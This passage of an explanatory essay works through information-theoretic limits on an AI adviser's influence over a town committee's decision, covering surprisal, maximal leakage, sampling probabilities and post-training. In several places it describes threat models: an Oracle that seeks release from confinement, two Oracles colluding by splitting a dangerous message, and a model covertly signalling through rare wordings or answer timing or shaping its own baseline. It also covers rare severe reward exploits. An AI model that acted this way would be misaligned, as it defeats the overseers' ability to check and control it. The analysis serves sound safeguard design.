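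Developers also use KL divergence to keep a model close to the one they started with while they train it to score highly on a reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a toy example in which a system can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits a flaw in the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. If the KL divergence is capped at its current level, pushing up the expected reward makes the exploits more extreme, while either their frequency or the quality of the ordinary answers falls. The system can thus stay under the cap and still produce rare, severe failures, unless the reward is bounded.

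### What the adviser knows

The limits so far depend on what a system outputs. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, start from what it knows. They measure control by how far a controller reduces the entropy of a physical system. An open-loop controller acts without observing the system's state, while a closed-loop controller observes it first. Their theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C),

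where ΔH_open is the largest reduction possible without observation and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller C. Each bit of observation can therefore buy at most one further bit of entropy reduction. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* puts the result the other way round, as a minimum amount of information that a controller must gather to achieve a given reduction.

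In the simplest example, a switch is in position 0 or 1, and a controller can only flip it or leave it alone. If both positions are equally likely, a controller that has not looked at the switch cannot reduce the entropy below 1 bit. Looking once gives the controller 1 bit of information, and it can then always leave the switch at 0 by flipping it if it is at 1.

Every term in the theorem is an average, so the theorem does not limit what a controller can do on a single occasion. Suppose there are ten such switches, and a controller reads them all on one occasion in 1,000, chosen at random, and otherwise does nothing. Its mutual information with the switches is only 0.01 bits, but when it does read them, it can set all ten to any combination of positions.

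A worst-case limit has to come from elsewhere. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies researchers who use the results of one analysis to decide what to try next on the same data. A result that takes up k bits has at most 2^k possible values. If the next step goes wrong with probability at most β for each value fixed in advance, it goes wrong with probability at most 2^k × β when the value depends on the data.

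The same argument applies to an adviser with inside knowledge. Suppose, for this paragraph only, that each of the four bidders would default with probability 0.02, independently of the others, and that the adviser knows which of them would. Choosing without this knowledge would lead to a default 2 per cent of the time. If the adviser names a defaulting bidder whenever there is one, the rate rises to 7.8 per cent. A letter from A to D takes up two bits, so the limit is 4 × 0.02, or 8 per cent.

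Issa and colleagues tighten this limit for advisers that make less use of what they know. They take the highest probability with which the adviser would give each answer, whatever the hidden facts, and use the sum of these probabilities in place of the factor 2^k. If the adviser never says "A" with a probability above 0.95, or any of the other three letters with a probability above 0.10, the sum is 1.25 and the limit on default falls from 8 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

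### What the inequality assumes

Both versions of the influence bound assume that P(E | a) is the same whether answer a comes from the system or from the baseline. The system must therefore affect the outcome only through its answer. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) describe question-answering systems of this kind and draw the influence as an arrow from the answer to the state of the world. If the committee's model could also email the bidders, the surprisal of "D" would not limit the effects of those emails.

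The inequality also covers effects that an answer has through its readers' reactions. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a respected system that causes a company's bankruptcy by predicting it, because investors lose confidence. If a baseline forecaster would make that prediction with probability 0.01, and the company would go bankrupt with probability 0.001 under the forecaster's answers, the prediction can raise the probability of bankruptcy to 0.10 at most. This limit holds only if investors react to the same words in the same way whoever wrote them. If they trust the system more than the forecaster, its reputation also affects the outcome, and the inequality does not cover that effect.

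The assumption also fails when the adviser has inside knowledge. If the adviser in the earlier example names D only when it knows that D will default, a default is certain once the committee hires D on its advice. Yet with a plain count as the baseline, the single-answer calculation gives a limit of only 4 × 0.02 = 0.08. That figure correctly limits the effect of giving the committee the letter D, but it doesn't cover what the adviser's choice reveals about bidder D, which would have defaulted if hired for any reason. To cover both, the committee would have to compare the adviser with a baseline that uses the same information.

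The committee must also fix q before it sees the answer. The inequality remains true for a q chosen afterwards, but it may no longer be informative. If someone declares after reading "D" that it was certain, its surprisal is zero, and the inequality reduces to the statement that the probability of default after "D" does not exceed itself. The committee might then mistakenly combine the new surprisal with a default rate it had established for a different distribution.

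### Five tests for a reference distribution

A defensible q has to pass five tests, one of which is that it is fixed in advance. Vyas and colleagues include this requirement in their definition, which calls for a rule, specified beforehand, that assigns a safe model to each protected work.

The system must also be unable to influence the distribution. Suppose the model writes the briefing papers for the expert panel and so raises the panel's probability of recommending D from 0.10 to 0.50. The surprisal of "D" falls to 1 bit. If the committee still uses the panel's old default rate of 0.048, it calculates a limit of 0.096, although the true probability of default after "D" is 0.30. The panel's default rate has risen to 0.16, which would give a valid limit of 0.32. But the committee has no reason to look for the change.

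Another test is whether the consequences of drawing answers from q would be acceptable. The inequality limits a harm's probability only relative to the baseline, so it doesn't protect against harms that the baseline makes likely. Kalai and colleagues note that their algorithm gives unsafe answers to a prompt if all the models in the group do. How large a factor people can tolerate depends on the harm. Ten bits can raise a probability from one in a million to about one in a thousand, which might be acceptable for a cost overrun but not for a bridge collapse.

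The committee must be able to estimate both q(a) and P_q(E). If the baseline is a language model, q(a) is easy to calculate. Comparing two models over all possible answers is harder. According to *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024), the divergence between two models can be calculated exactly for a single token. For whole texts, the paper's method estimates the KL divergence by sampling. Sampling suits an average, but it can miss a rare answer for which the ratio between the two models' probabilities is large. A thousand samples have about a 90 per cent chance of missing an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 times.

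Estimates of P_q(E) usually come from experience, which is a poor guide to very rare outcomes. If the town had followed the panel's advice on 1,000 similar contracts without a default, the default rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 per cent. For an answer that the panel gives one time in ten, the limit would then be 3 per cent. The past contracts must also resemble the new one, because a low average risk over many contracts is compatible with a high risk on an unusual one.

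Finally, q must not be close to zero for useful answers. If the panel would never give a particular good solution, that solution has infinite surprisal and the inequality sets no limit for it. A rule that blocked every answer above 5 bits would reject anything the baseline gives less than one time in 32, however good it was. The problem is much worse for long answers. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between two harmless language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the text, because small differences in wording multiply from token to token. They expect more overlap when the answer's form is tightly restricted, as with a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

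## Counting the permitted answers

The plain count in the committee's table assigns log2 N bits to each of the N answers a system may return. This equals the answer's surprisal under a uniform reference distribution, which gives every permitted answer probability 1/N. Each of the committee's four letters therefore counts as 2 bits, however often the model or the panel would give it.

A count easily passes several of the tests for a reference distribution. The committee fixes it by writing the list, the model cannot change it, and every permitted answer has a nonzero probability. The influence bound then limits the probability of any outcome to N times what it would be if the answer were drawn at random from the list. The last column below applies this bound to an outcome that has a one-in-a-million chance under such a draw.

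| What the system may return | Permitted answers | Bits | Limit on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 2 in a million |
| One of the four bids | 4 | 2 | 4 in a million |
| Five binary digits | 32 | 5 | 32 in a million |
| One option out of 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10^1,000 | 3,322 | none |

The last row is 200 times log2(100,000), or 200 × 16.61 ≈ 3,322 bits. Nearly all 200-token sequences are gibberish, so this limit is far above the few hundred bits a language model needs to encode an ordinary text of the same length. A limit based on counting is useful only for short answers.

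### The low-bandwidth Oracle

In AI safety research, an Oracle is a system that can only answer questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists two proposed safeguards for Oracles: restricting answers to "yes" or "no", and resetting the system after each question. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) combines similar ideas in a design called the low-bandwidth Oracle.

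In the worst case, the system is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would lead to its release from confinement, and escaping brings it the highest possible reward. An Oracle that could return any text would therefore choose such an output. The low-bandwidth Oracle can choose only from a list that its designers have checked, so it cannot give a dangerous output that is not on the list.

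For questions that need more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. This is a weaker safeguard than a checked list, because the committee can consider what would follow from each of four letters, but nobody can read 10^1,000 texts. A length cap therefore depends on an estimate, and an arbitrarily intelligent system might find a shorter dangerous message than its designers thought possible. The number of answers matters mainly because people can check a short list, and a million harmless answers would still be safer than two if one of the two were disastrous.

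The design also confines rewards to one episode, meaning one question and the events that settle its reward. In one example, the Oracle picks from a list the company whose shares it predicts will do best over the next week. It receives 1 if those shares come first, 0 if they come last, and something in between otherwise. If its reward also depended on later episodes, it could gain by giving a series of answers that are individually safe but together lead to its release.

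Some questions do not suit the design. If the Oracle makes an unlikely possibility likely by naming it, it determines the outcome instead of describing it. Other answers are hard to judge afterwards. For a choice between research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose funding both the recommended project and a randomly chosen one, and rewarding the Oracle for the difference. A committee that can fund only one project could not make this comparison.

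Splitting a question between several Oracles can defeat the limit. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so they ask one Oracle for the first five binary digits of the answer and another for the last five. This is safe if they can verify the first half, give the reward and shut down that Oracle before they consult the other. If they can judge the halves only together, each Oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain if the users act on it. Checking the 32 possible values of each half does not check all 1,024 combinations. The committee would face the same problem on a smaller scale if it asked one system which pair contained the best bid and another whether that bid was first or second in its pair, because the two one-bit answers together identify a contractor.

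### What one of N answers can be worth

The single-answer limit does not cover an adviser with inside knowledge, because the adviser's choice of answer also reveals facts. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, deals with this case. It studies how much an observer can learn about a secret from a program's output.

Let x stand for the hidden facts, with prior probabilities π(x), and let P(y|x) be the probability that the adviser gives answer y when the facts are x. The reader makes a decision w and receives a payoff g(x,w), which is never negative. The best expected payoff without advice is

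V0 = max over w of Σ π(x) × g(x,w).

With advice, the reader can choose a different w for each answer, so the best expected payoff is

V1 = Σ over y of [max over w of Σ π(x) × P(y|x) × g(x,w)].

Now take the term for a single answer. P(y|x) is at most 1 and no payoff is negative, so replacing P(y|x) by 1 cannot make the term smaller. The replacement turns the term into V0. There are N such terms, and therefore

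V1 ≤ N × V0.

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) use this argument in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* to prove a tighter limit, from which the factor N follows. The result holds for any prior, any non-negative payoff and any adviser, however much it knows.

*On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) gives an example that reaches the limit. Six voters each choose one of two candidates independently and with equal probability, so an outsider has a 1 in 64 chance of guessing all six votes. One candidate's total can take seven values, from 0 to 6. Learning this total raises the outsider's chance of a correct guess to 7 in 64.

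Payoffs must not be negative, because the ratio of the expected payoff with information to the expected payoff without it can otherwise be meaningless. Someone who wins or loses one pound on a coin toss expects to gain nothing without information, but gains a pound every time after a truthful one-bit tip, so the ratio would require dividing by zero. If the payoffs are measured from the worst result, they become two pounds for a win and zero for a loss, and the tip doubles the expected payoff from one pound to two.

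The proof also assumes that the payoff depends only on the hidden facts and the reader's decision. This assumption fails when an opponent reacts to the adviser's existence. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a defender can guess which of two equally likely states is real, or decline to guess. Without an adviser, the defender declines, an attacker plays its best move against that choice, and the defender receives 3. If an AI privately tells the defender the state, the attacker expects a correct guess and changes its move, and the defender receives only 2. A single decision-maker could ignore unhelpful advice and lose nothing, but this defender would be better off without the AI. In a different game, an adviser's presence might deter an attack and raise the defender's payoff by more than a factor of N.

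### Why Shannon's average fails here

Mutual information is an unreliable measure of what an adviser reveals because it can rank leaks in the wrong order. Smith demonstrates this misranking with two programs, and the table gives his figures for a secret of 80 random binary digits.

| What the program prints | Mutual information (bits) | Possible outputs | Count (bits) | Chance of guessing the secret in one try |
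|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole secret if it ends in 000, otherwise just "1" | 10.17 | 2^77 + 1 | 77 | 1 in 8 |
| The last 11 digits | 11 | 2^11 | 11 | 1 in 2^69 |

Measured by mutual information, the program that prints 11 digits leaks slightly more than the other. Yet it leaves an attacker with 69 unknown digits, while the other program reveals the entire secret one time in eight. Mutual information averages those cases with the seven in eight in which the attacker learns almost nothing. Textbooks such as *Elements of Information Theory* use mutual information for channels that carry many messages, and *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) notes that it does not suit an attacker who sees only one output or a few.

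Counting the possible outputs ranks the programs correctly. Smith proves that if a program involves no chance and every secret is equally likely, seeing the output multiplies the probability of guessing the secret on the first try by exactly the number of possible outputs.

Which program makes the secret easier to guess can depend on the prior. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) replies to Smith that, under a different distribution of secrets, it is the 11-digit program. For example, if the secret never ends in 000, the other program always prints "1" and reveals nothing. The 77-bit count is then still a valid upper limit, but a very loose one.

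Smith doubts that a single number can cover every threat. A third program, which always prints all but the last three binary digits, has almost the same count as the all-or-nothing one. An attacker with eight guesses would prefer the third program, because eight guesses are always enough. But if a wrong guess set off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program might be more dangerous, because the attacker can see from its output whether a guess is safe.

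### How much of the count an adviser uses

An adviser that could give N answers may reveal much less than log2 N bits. The proof also works with the smaller factor described earlier, which we get by taking the highest probability with which the adviser would give each answer and adding these probabilities together. The base-2 logarithm of this sum is the maximal leakage.

For the restrained adviser in the earlier example, the sum was 1.25, so its maximal leakage is 0.32 bits, whereas counting the permitted letters gives 2 bits. An adviser that gave the letters with fixed probabilities regardless of the facts would have a sum of 1 and a leakage of zero. Noise also lowers the leakage. If it flips a truthful yes-or-no answer a quarter of the time, the sum is 1.5 and the leakage is 0.58 bits.

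Issa and colleagues show that the limit still holds if the reader decides what to guess only after seeing the answer, may guess several times, or needs only to come close. Maximal leakage is never below mutual information and can exceed any fixed multiple of it. Unlike a count, the tighter limit requires the committee to know how the adviser would behave under every possible set of facts. The committee can estimate this from samples only if it knows a lower limit on the probability of the rarest facts, and the rarer those facts are, the more samples it needs.

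Both N and maximal leakage limit an average over the adviser's answers. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, define a version for a single answer y:

leakage of y = log2 of the largest value of P(x|y) / π(x).

This is the largest factor by which the answer raises the probability of any set of hidden facts, in bits. They compare two advisers that each know which of three equally likely facts is true. One names the true fact with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6, so every answer doubles the probability of the fact it names and leaks 1 bit. The other adviser follows this pattern:

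| True fact | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fact 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Fact 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Both advisers have a maximal leakage of 1 bit. But the second adviser gives Answer 3 one time in six, and that answer proves that Fact 3 is true. This triples the fact's probability and leaks 1.58 bits.

The number of permitted answers does not limit how much a single answer can leak. *Context-aware Privacy Bounds for Linear Queries* (2026) gives a ceiling that depends only on the prior. The ceiling is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the probability of the rarest facts. An adviser that says "yes" only when a one-in-a-million fact is true leaks 19.93 bits with that one-bit answer. The factor of 2 still holds on average because the adviser almost always says "no". In the earlier example of an adviser with inside knowledge, every bidder had a 0.02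 probability of default. If that adviser names D only when it knows that D will default, its answer raises the probability of that default from 0.02 to 1. That is a factor of 50, so the answer leaks 5.64 bits even though it counts for only 2 bits.

### A short list can still contain a disaster

Suppose a government asks a system whether to launch a strike, permits only "yes" or "no", and always follows the advice. A strike would certainly lead to war, and holding back would certainly avoid it. The answer counts as only one bit, but it determines whether there is a war. A coin flip would carry a 50 per cent risk of war, so the influence bound on the probability of war is 2 × 0.50 = 1, which rules nothing out.

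With a uniform reference distribution, the limit is the sum of the risks on the list, because N times the average of P(E | a) is the total of P(E | a) over all the answers. For the four bids, the total is 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.30 = 0.36, the figure in the earlier table. Adding harmless answers to the list doesn't change the limit, because it raises N and lowers the average risk by the same factor. Adding an answer that would certainly cause a default raises the total by 1, which makes the limit useless.

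The limit helps when the committee knows only the average risk of the answers. If it knew the risk of each one, it could strike the dangerous ones off the list and wouldn't need the limit. If about 9 per cent of all firms that bid for such contracts would default, a randomly chosen bid would carry roughly that risk, and no letter could raise it above 36 per cent. The town may find this average hard to estimate, because it has records only for the bidders it hired. For free text, the average doesn't help. Almost all random sequences of tokens are harmless, since nobody would act on them, but the few that a capable system would choose may not be.

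### Which answers count as the same

The number of permitted answers depends on which answers are treated as different. If the model may use ten wordings for each of the four letters, the list has 40 answers and each counts as 5.32 bits instead of 2. Surprisal under a non-uniform distribution also depends on this choice. Treating several wordings as one answer adds their probabilities together, which can lower the surprisal but never raise it.

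Semantic entropy applies this pooling to a model's answers. The method samples several answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy over the groups. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a post by OATML, the Oxford machine learning group behind the measure, presents it as progress on unreliable answers such as invented legal precedents. If the committee's model had ten equally likely wordings for every letter, its entropy would be 3.92 bits over wordings but only 0.60 over meanings. The 3.32-bit difference comes from varied phrasing and does not indicate doubt about the bids.

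Low semantic entropy means that a model answers consistently, but its answers may still be wrong. Sebastian Farquhar, one of the researchers, told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method does not catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic. A model that recommended the same ruinous bid every time, in different words, would have a semantic entropy of zero.

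Pooling causes a different problem for an influence bound. The pooled limit covers the average effect of the wordings, weighted by how often the baseline uses each one, but a system may choose a wording that the baseline hardly ever uses.

Suppose the panel has two ways of describing bidder D. In 99 of every 100 recommendations of D, it writes that D finishes one project in four late, and in the other it writes that D finishes three in four on time. The committee signs without asking for a guarantee 5 per cent of the time after the first wording and 50 per cent of the time after the second. It always asks for a guarantee when the panel recommends A, B or C.

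| | Pooled answer "D" | The rare wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the panel | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Surprisal (bits) | 3.32 | 9.97 |
| Limit on signing without a guarantee | 0.0545 | 5.45 (empty) |
| True probability | 0.0545 on average | 0.50 |

The pooled limit is correct for the panel's usual mixture of wordings, but a model that always used the rare wording would exceed it by a factor of nine. The limit calculated for that wording alone still holds, but it doesn't rule anything out.

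Differences of this kind occur among real readers. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When they described the certain option as saving 200 people, 72 per cent preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When they described it as 400 people dying, only 22 per cent did. Some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would give the two descriptions slightly different meanings. This possibility further complicates pooling, because someone has to decide which wordings are equivalent before knowing how readers will take them.

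The committee can avoid the problem by writing one text for each letter in advance and having a simple program read the model's choice and display the matching text. Each pool then contains a single wording, which has the same effect whether the panel or the model chose the letter. The committee never sees anything else the model wrote. Issa and colleagues prove that processing an output in this way cannot increase its maximal leakage, so the displayed text reveals at most 2 bits on average, which corresponds to the factor of 4.

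The program should also display its text at a fixed time, because a model that could choose among 16 moments to answer could convey 4 more bits. Issa and colleagues report that attackers have used the timing of keystrokes to cut the number of passwords they had to try by a factor of at least 250. In their model, releasing messages only at fixed intervals can make the leakage as small as the designer likes, though with longer waits, while delaying each message by an independent random time cannot. A fixed hour would hardly inconvenience the committee, but fixed wording has a real drawback, because the model can no longer explain its recommendation.

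## The model's own sampling probabilities

Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could reasonably assign probabilities to a set of possible novels. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so anyone who can run it can calculate the probability of a whole novel, or of the committee's letter "D". That probability is specific to the model and its settings, and does not measure how likely a human author was to write the same text.

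### Adding up the tokens

Since an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its surprisal is a sum:

surprisal of the answer = Σ −log2 P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Suppose the model writes "Choose bid D" instead of the letter alone, and each word is a single token, with probabilities 0.50, 0.50 and 0.01. The tokens contribute 1, 1 and 6.64 bits, or 8.64 in total. The end-of-answer marker is also a token, but it adds almost no information if the model nearly always stops after the letter.

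A model can score a text it did not write. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) explains that generating a text takes one pass through the network per token, while scoring a finished text takes a single pass. The committee could just as easily calculate the surprisal of the expert panel's report under the model.

Calculating the surprisal requires the model's probabilities. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters. If a model runs only on a company's servers, the company's interface may return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, or none at all. The experiments in *The Alignment Tax* (2026) used Ollama, a program for running open models, and obtained the ten most probable tokens at each step. Such a list would cover all four of the committee's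 letters. A token outside the list can be no more probable than the tenth token, so the list gives only a minimum for its surprisal.

### Temperature and truncation

The sum is valid only for one set of weights and one complete prompt. Developers often put a system prompt, which users may not see, before the user's question, and changing one line of it can change every probability that follows. If the developer changes the system prompt or updates the model's weights after the committee asks its question but before it calculates the sum, the result describes a different source.

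Users or developers also set a temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. At temperature T, the sampling program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The table shows the effect on a token with probability 0.1 when the only alternative has probability 0.9, and on the committee's "D", assuming that the earlier figures were for temperature 1.

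| Temperature | Probability of the 0.1 token | Surprisal (bits) | Probability of "D" | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 6.36 | 0.00012 | 12.99 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0.068 | 3.87 |

At temperature 2, the 0.1 token's probability rises to 0.25, because the square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.316 and 0.949, and 0.316 is a quarter of their sum. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token. That token then has probability 1 and a surprisal of 0 bits, while every other token has infinite surprisal. The committee's "D" can therefore have a surprisal of 4 bits, 13 bits or infinity even when the bids, the question and the weights are the same.

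Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. The common "top-p" rule keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With a threshold of 0.9, the committee's model would keep only A and give it every time. With 0.95, it would keep A and B, with probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06. It could not answer "D" in either case. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that every sequence of tokens has a probability above zero without truncation. Every surprisal is then finite. If a system sampled with truncation, scoring its answer with untruncated probabilities gives the surprisal for the wrong source.

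### One text, many token sequences

The same text can correspond to several sequences of tokens. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, a model can build the word "sampler" from "sam" and "pler", or from "sa", "mp" and "ler". The text's exact probability is the sum of the probabilities of all such sequences, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the text. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that calculating this sum is #P-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

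People usually score only the sequence that the model's tokeniser would produce. This sequence holds most of the text's probability because models learn from text divided in that way. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the probability of the other sequences by sampling them. Including it changed the logarithm of the text's probability by no more than 0.5 per cent in most cases, but by more for texts with long, complex words. For a 300-bit text, 0.5 per cent is 1.5 bits. But Pohl and colleagues found that this kind of sampling often underestimates the total considerably, so the true difference may be larger.

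Leaving out some of the token sequences that produce the answer's text makes its probability too low and its surprisal too high, so an influence bound calculated from that surprisal is looser than necessary but still valid. Adding the probabilities of these sequences is safer than pooling paraphrases, because a reader sees the same text whichever tokens the model used.

### Rounding and server load

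Even with the same weights, prompt and settings, two computers may calculate slightly different probabilities. Computers round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounded total. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature 0 on twelve hardware set-ups, which differed in the type and number of processors and in how many requests they handled at once. In one example, two runs produced the same text up to a certain point. For the next token, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while the second gave them 46.64 and 46.65 per cent.

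At temperature 1, this difference would change the surprisal of "know" by only 0.09 bits. At temperature 0, the probability of "know" fell from 1 in the first run to 0 in the second, and everything after it could differ too. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups. With 32-bit numbers, that variation disappeared.

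Users of a commercial service cannot control these conditions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that such services give varying answers even at temperature 0. Willison (2025) quotes the lab's explanation that the number of requests a server processes together changes with its load. In one test, 1,000 identical requests to a large open model produced 80 different outputs, all identical for the first 102 tokens (msuiche, *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*).

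Software can remove this variation, but it slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version with an average slowdown of 34 per cent. This version also works above temperature 0, where the user supplies a seed, a number that determines the random choices. If the committee fixes the seed and everything else, the model gives the same answer every time, and that answer has a surprisal of 0 bits. The 6.64 bits for "D" therefore apply to runs with randomly chosen seeds.

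### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the user may see little or none of it. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is then a sum over every possible chain z:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) and *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) distinguish this sum from the probability that the model assigns to the answer when it answers without reasoning.

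Suppose the committee's model reasons before it picks a letter. In one run out of 100, the reasoning concludes that D is the best bid, and the model then writes "D" with near certainty. In the other 99 runs, it almost never writes "D". If the interface reported the probability of the final letter, it would show nearly 1 in the run that recommended D, which is a surprisal of almost 0 bits. But the probability of "D" summed over all the reasoning the model might have done is 0.01, so its surprisal is still 6.64 bits.

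Adding the surprisal of the reasoning has the opposite effect. A chain of 1,000 tokens at half a bit each contributes 500 bits, nearly all from chance differences between chains that reach the same conclusion. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) points out that in reasoning models, many different chains can lead to one answer, so the probability of a complete transcript understates the support for its answer.

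Nobody can list all the chains, but the committee can run the question repeatedly and count how often each letter comes up. If "D" came up ten times in 1,000 runs, its probability would be between about 0.5 and 1.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, so its surprisal would be between about 5.8 and 7.7 bits. This method works even if the interface reports no probabilities.

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, tracked how the probabilities of a model's final answers change as it reasons. They stopped each chain of reasoning at selected points, generated many independent continuations from each point, and recorded the final answers. They did this for sixteen open-weight models on four sets of questions. In one chain, 12 was the most probable answer at first, but 18 later overtook it. The surprisal of "18" was therefore high at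 the start and low near the end, so a figure for it also has to specify the point in the reasoning to which it applies.

Counting fails for long answers because a 300-token justification is unlikely to appear twice. The committee could instead sample some chains, calculate the text's probability after each, and take the average. But if almost all of that probability comes from a few rare chains that happen to draft the same text, a modest sample will probably miss them and give a surprisal that is too high.

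### How post-training narrows the answers

A newly trained language model only continues text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers and then on human preferences or automatic scores. This stage can greatly change an answer's surprisal.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, examine the theoretical extreme. If training does nothing except maximise a reward, and one answer has the highest reward, the ideal result is a model that always gives that answer, with a surprisal of zero. Developers usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. The ideal result then becomes

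new probability of x = original probability of x × e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where r(x) is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the original model gives "D" a probability of 0.01, and "D" earns a reward 5β higher than each of the other letters. Since e^5 is about 148, the weight of "D" rises to 1.48, against 0.99 for the other three together. Its new probability is 0.60, and its surprisal falls from 6.64 to 0.74 bits. The reward might reflect better judgement about bids, or it might have a flaw that favours D. The surprisal is the same in both cases.

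Post-training also narrows the output distributions of real models. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared the original and post-trained versions of Llama models, using 50 sampled answers for each prompt. They measured the branching factor, which is the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same average entropy per token. Post-training reduced it by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2, which is a fall in entropy from 3.58 to 0.26 bits per token. In another family of models, *The Alignment Tax* found that a post-training method called direct preference optimisation reduced entropy per token by 34 per cent on 200 questions.

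These two measurements count every difference in wording. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) also used a separate model to measure how far answers differed in meaning. They tested 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt.

| Olmo 3 version | Share of the original diversity of meaning |
|---|---|
| Trained to reason before answering | 38% |
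| Trained to answer directly | 34% |
| Trained only by reward | 93% |

Word variety stayed about the same or increased, so the first two versions often expressed the same content in many different ways. Switching off the reasoning in the first version did not restore the lost diversity. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the training data. For example, the reasoning version learned from the outputs of only two other models.

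Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 per cent of the reduction remained on one set of programming tasks and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions. A low surprisal after post-training may therefore mean that the model has become more reliable, that it has stopped giving equally good alternatives, or both.

Different models may also converge on the same answers. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored their similarity on a scale where unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

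*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that unrelated answers are too easy a comparison. When the study compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the earlier study passed that mark two to three times as often, so the objection does not account for all of the effect. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests.

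Schaeffer and colleagues also asked each of 15 models 50 times for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. The river comparison would have a surprisal of 0.31 bits for someone who knew only that the answer came from this pool. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of answers. This result counts against the view of Karouzos and colleagues that methods applied after training cannot solve the problem alone, although it does not show that a prompt can restore everything the original model would have written. It also means that a hidden system prompt can make a model's answers look more or less surprising without further training.

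### Which prompts to count

The figure of 6.64 bits for "D" assumes that the committee's exact prompt is the right one to condition on. Suppose D was both the last bid on the list and the most expensive, and many other towns have asked the same model to choose between four bids. Suppose also that, across those towns, the model recommends the last bid 20 per cent of the time and the most expensive bid 3 per cent of the time. The same advice then has a surprisal of 2.32 bits when described as recommending the last bid, and 5.06 bits when described as recommending the most expensive one.

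Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which one we use. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this affects all the main interpretations of probability, not only the one that defines it as a frequency but also those that treat it as a degree of belief or a physical tendency.

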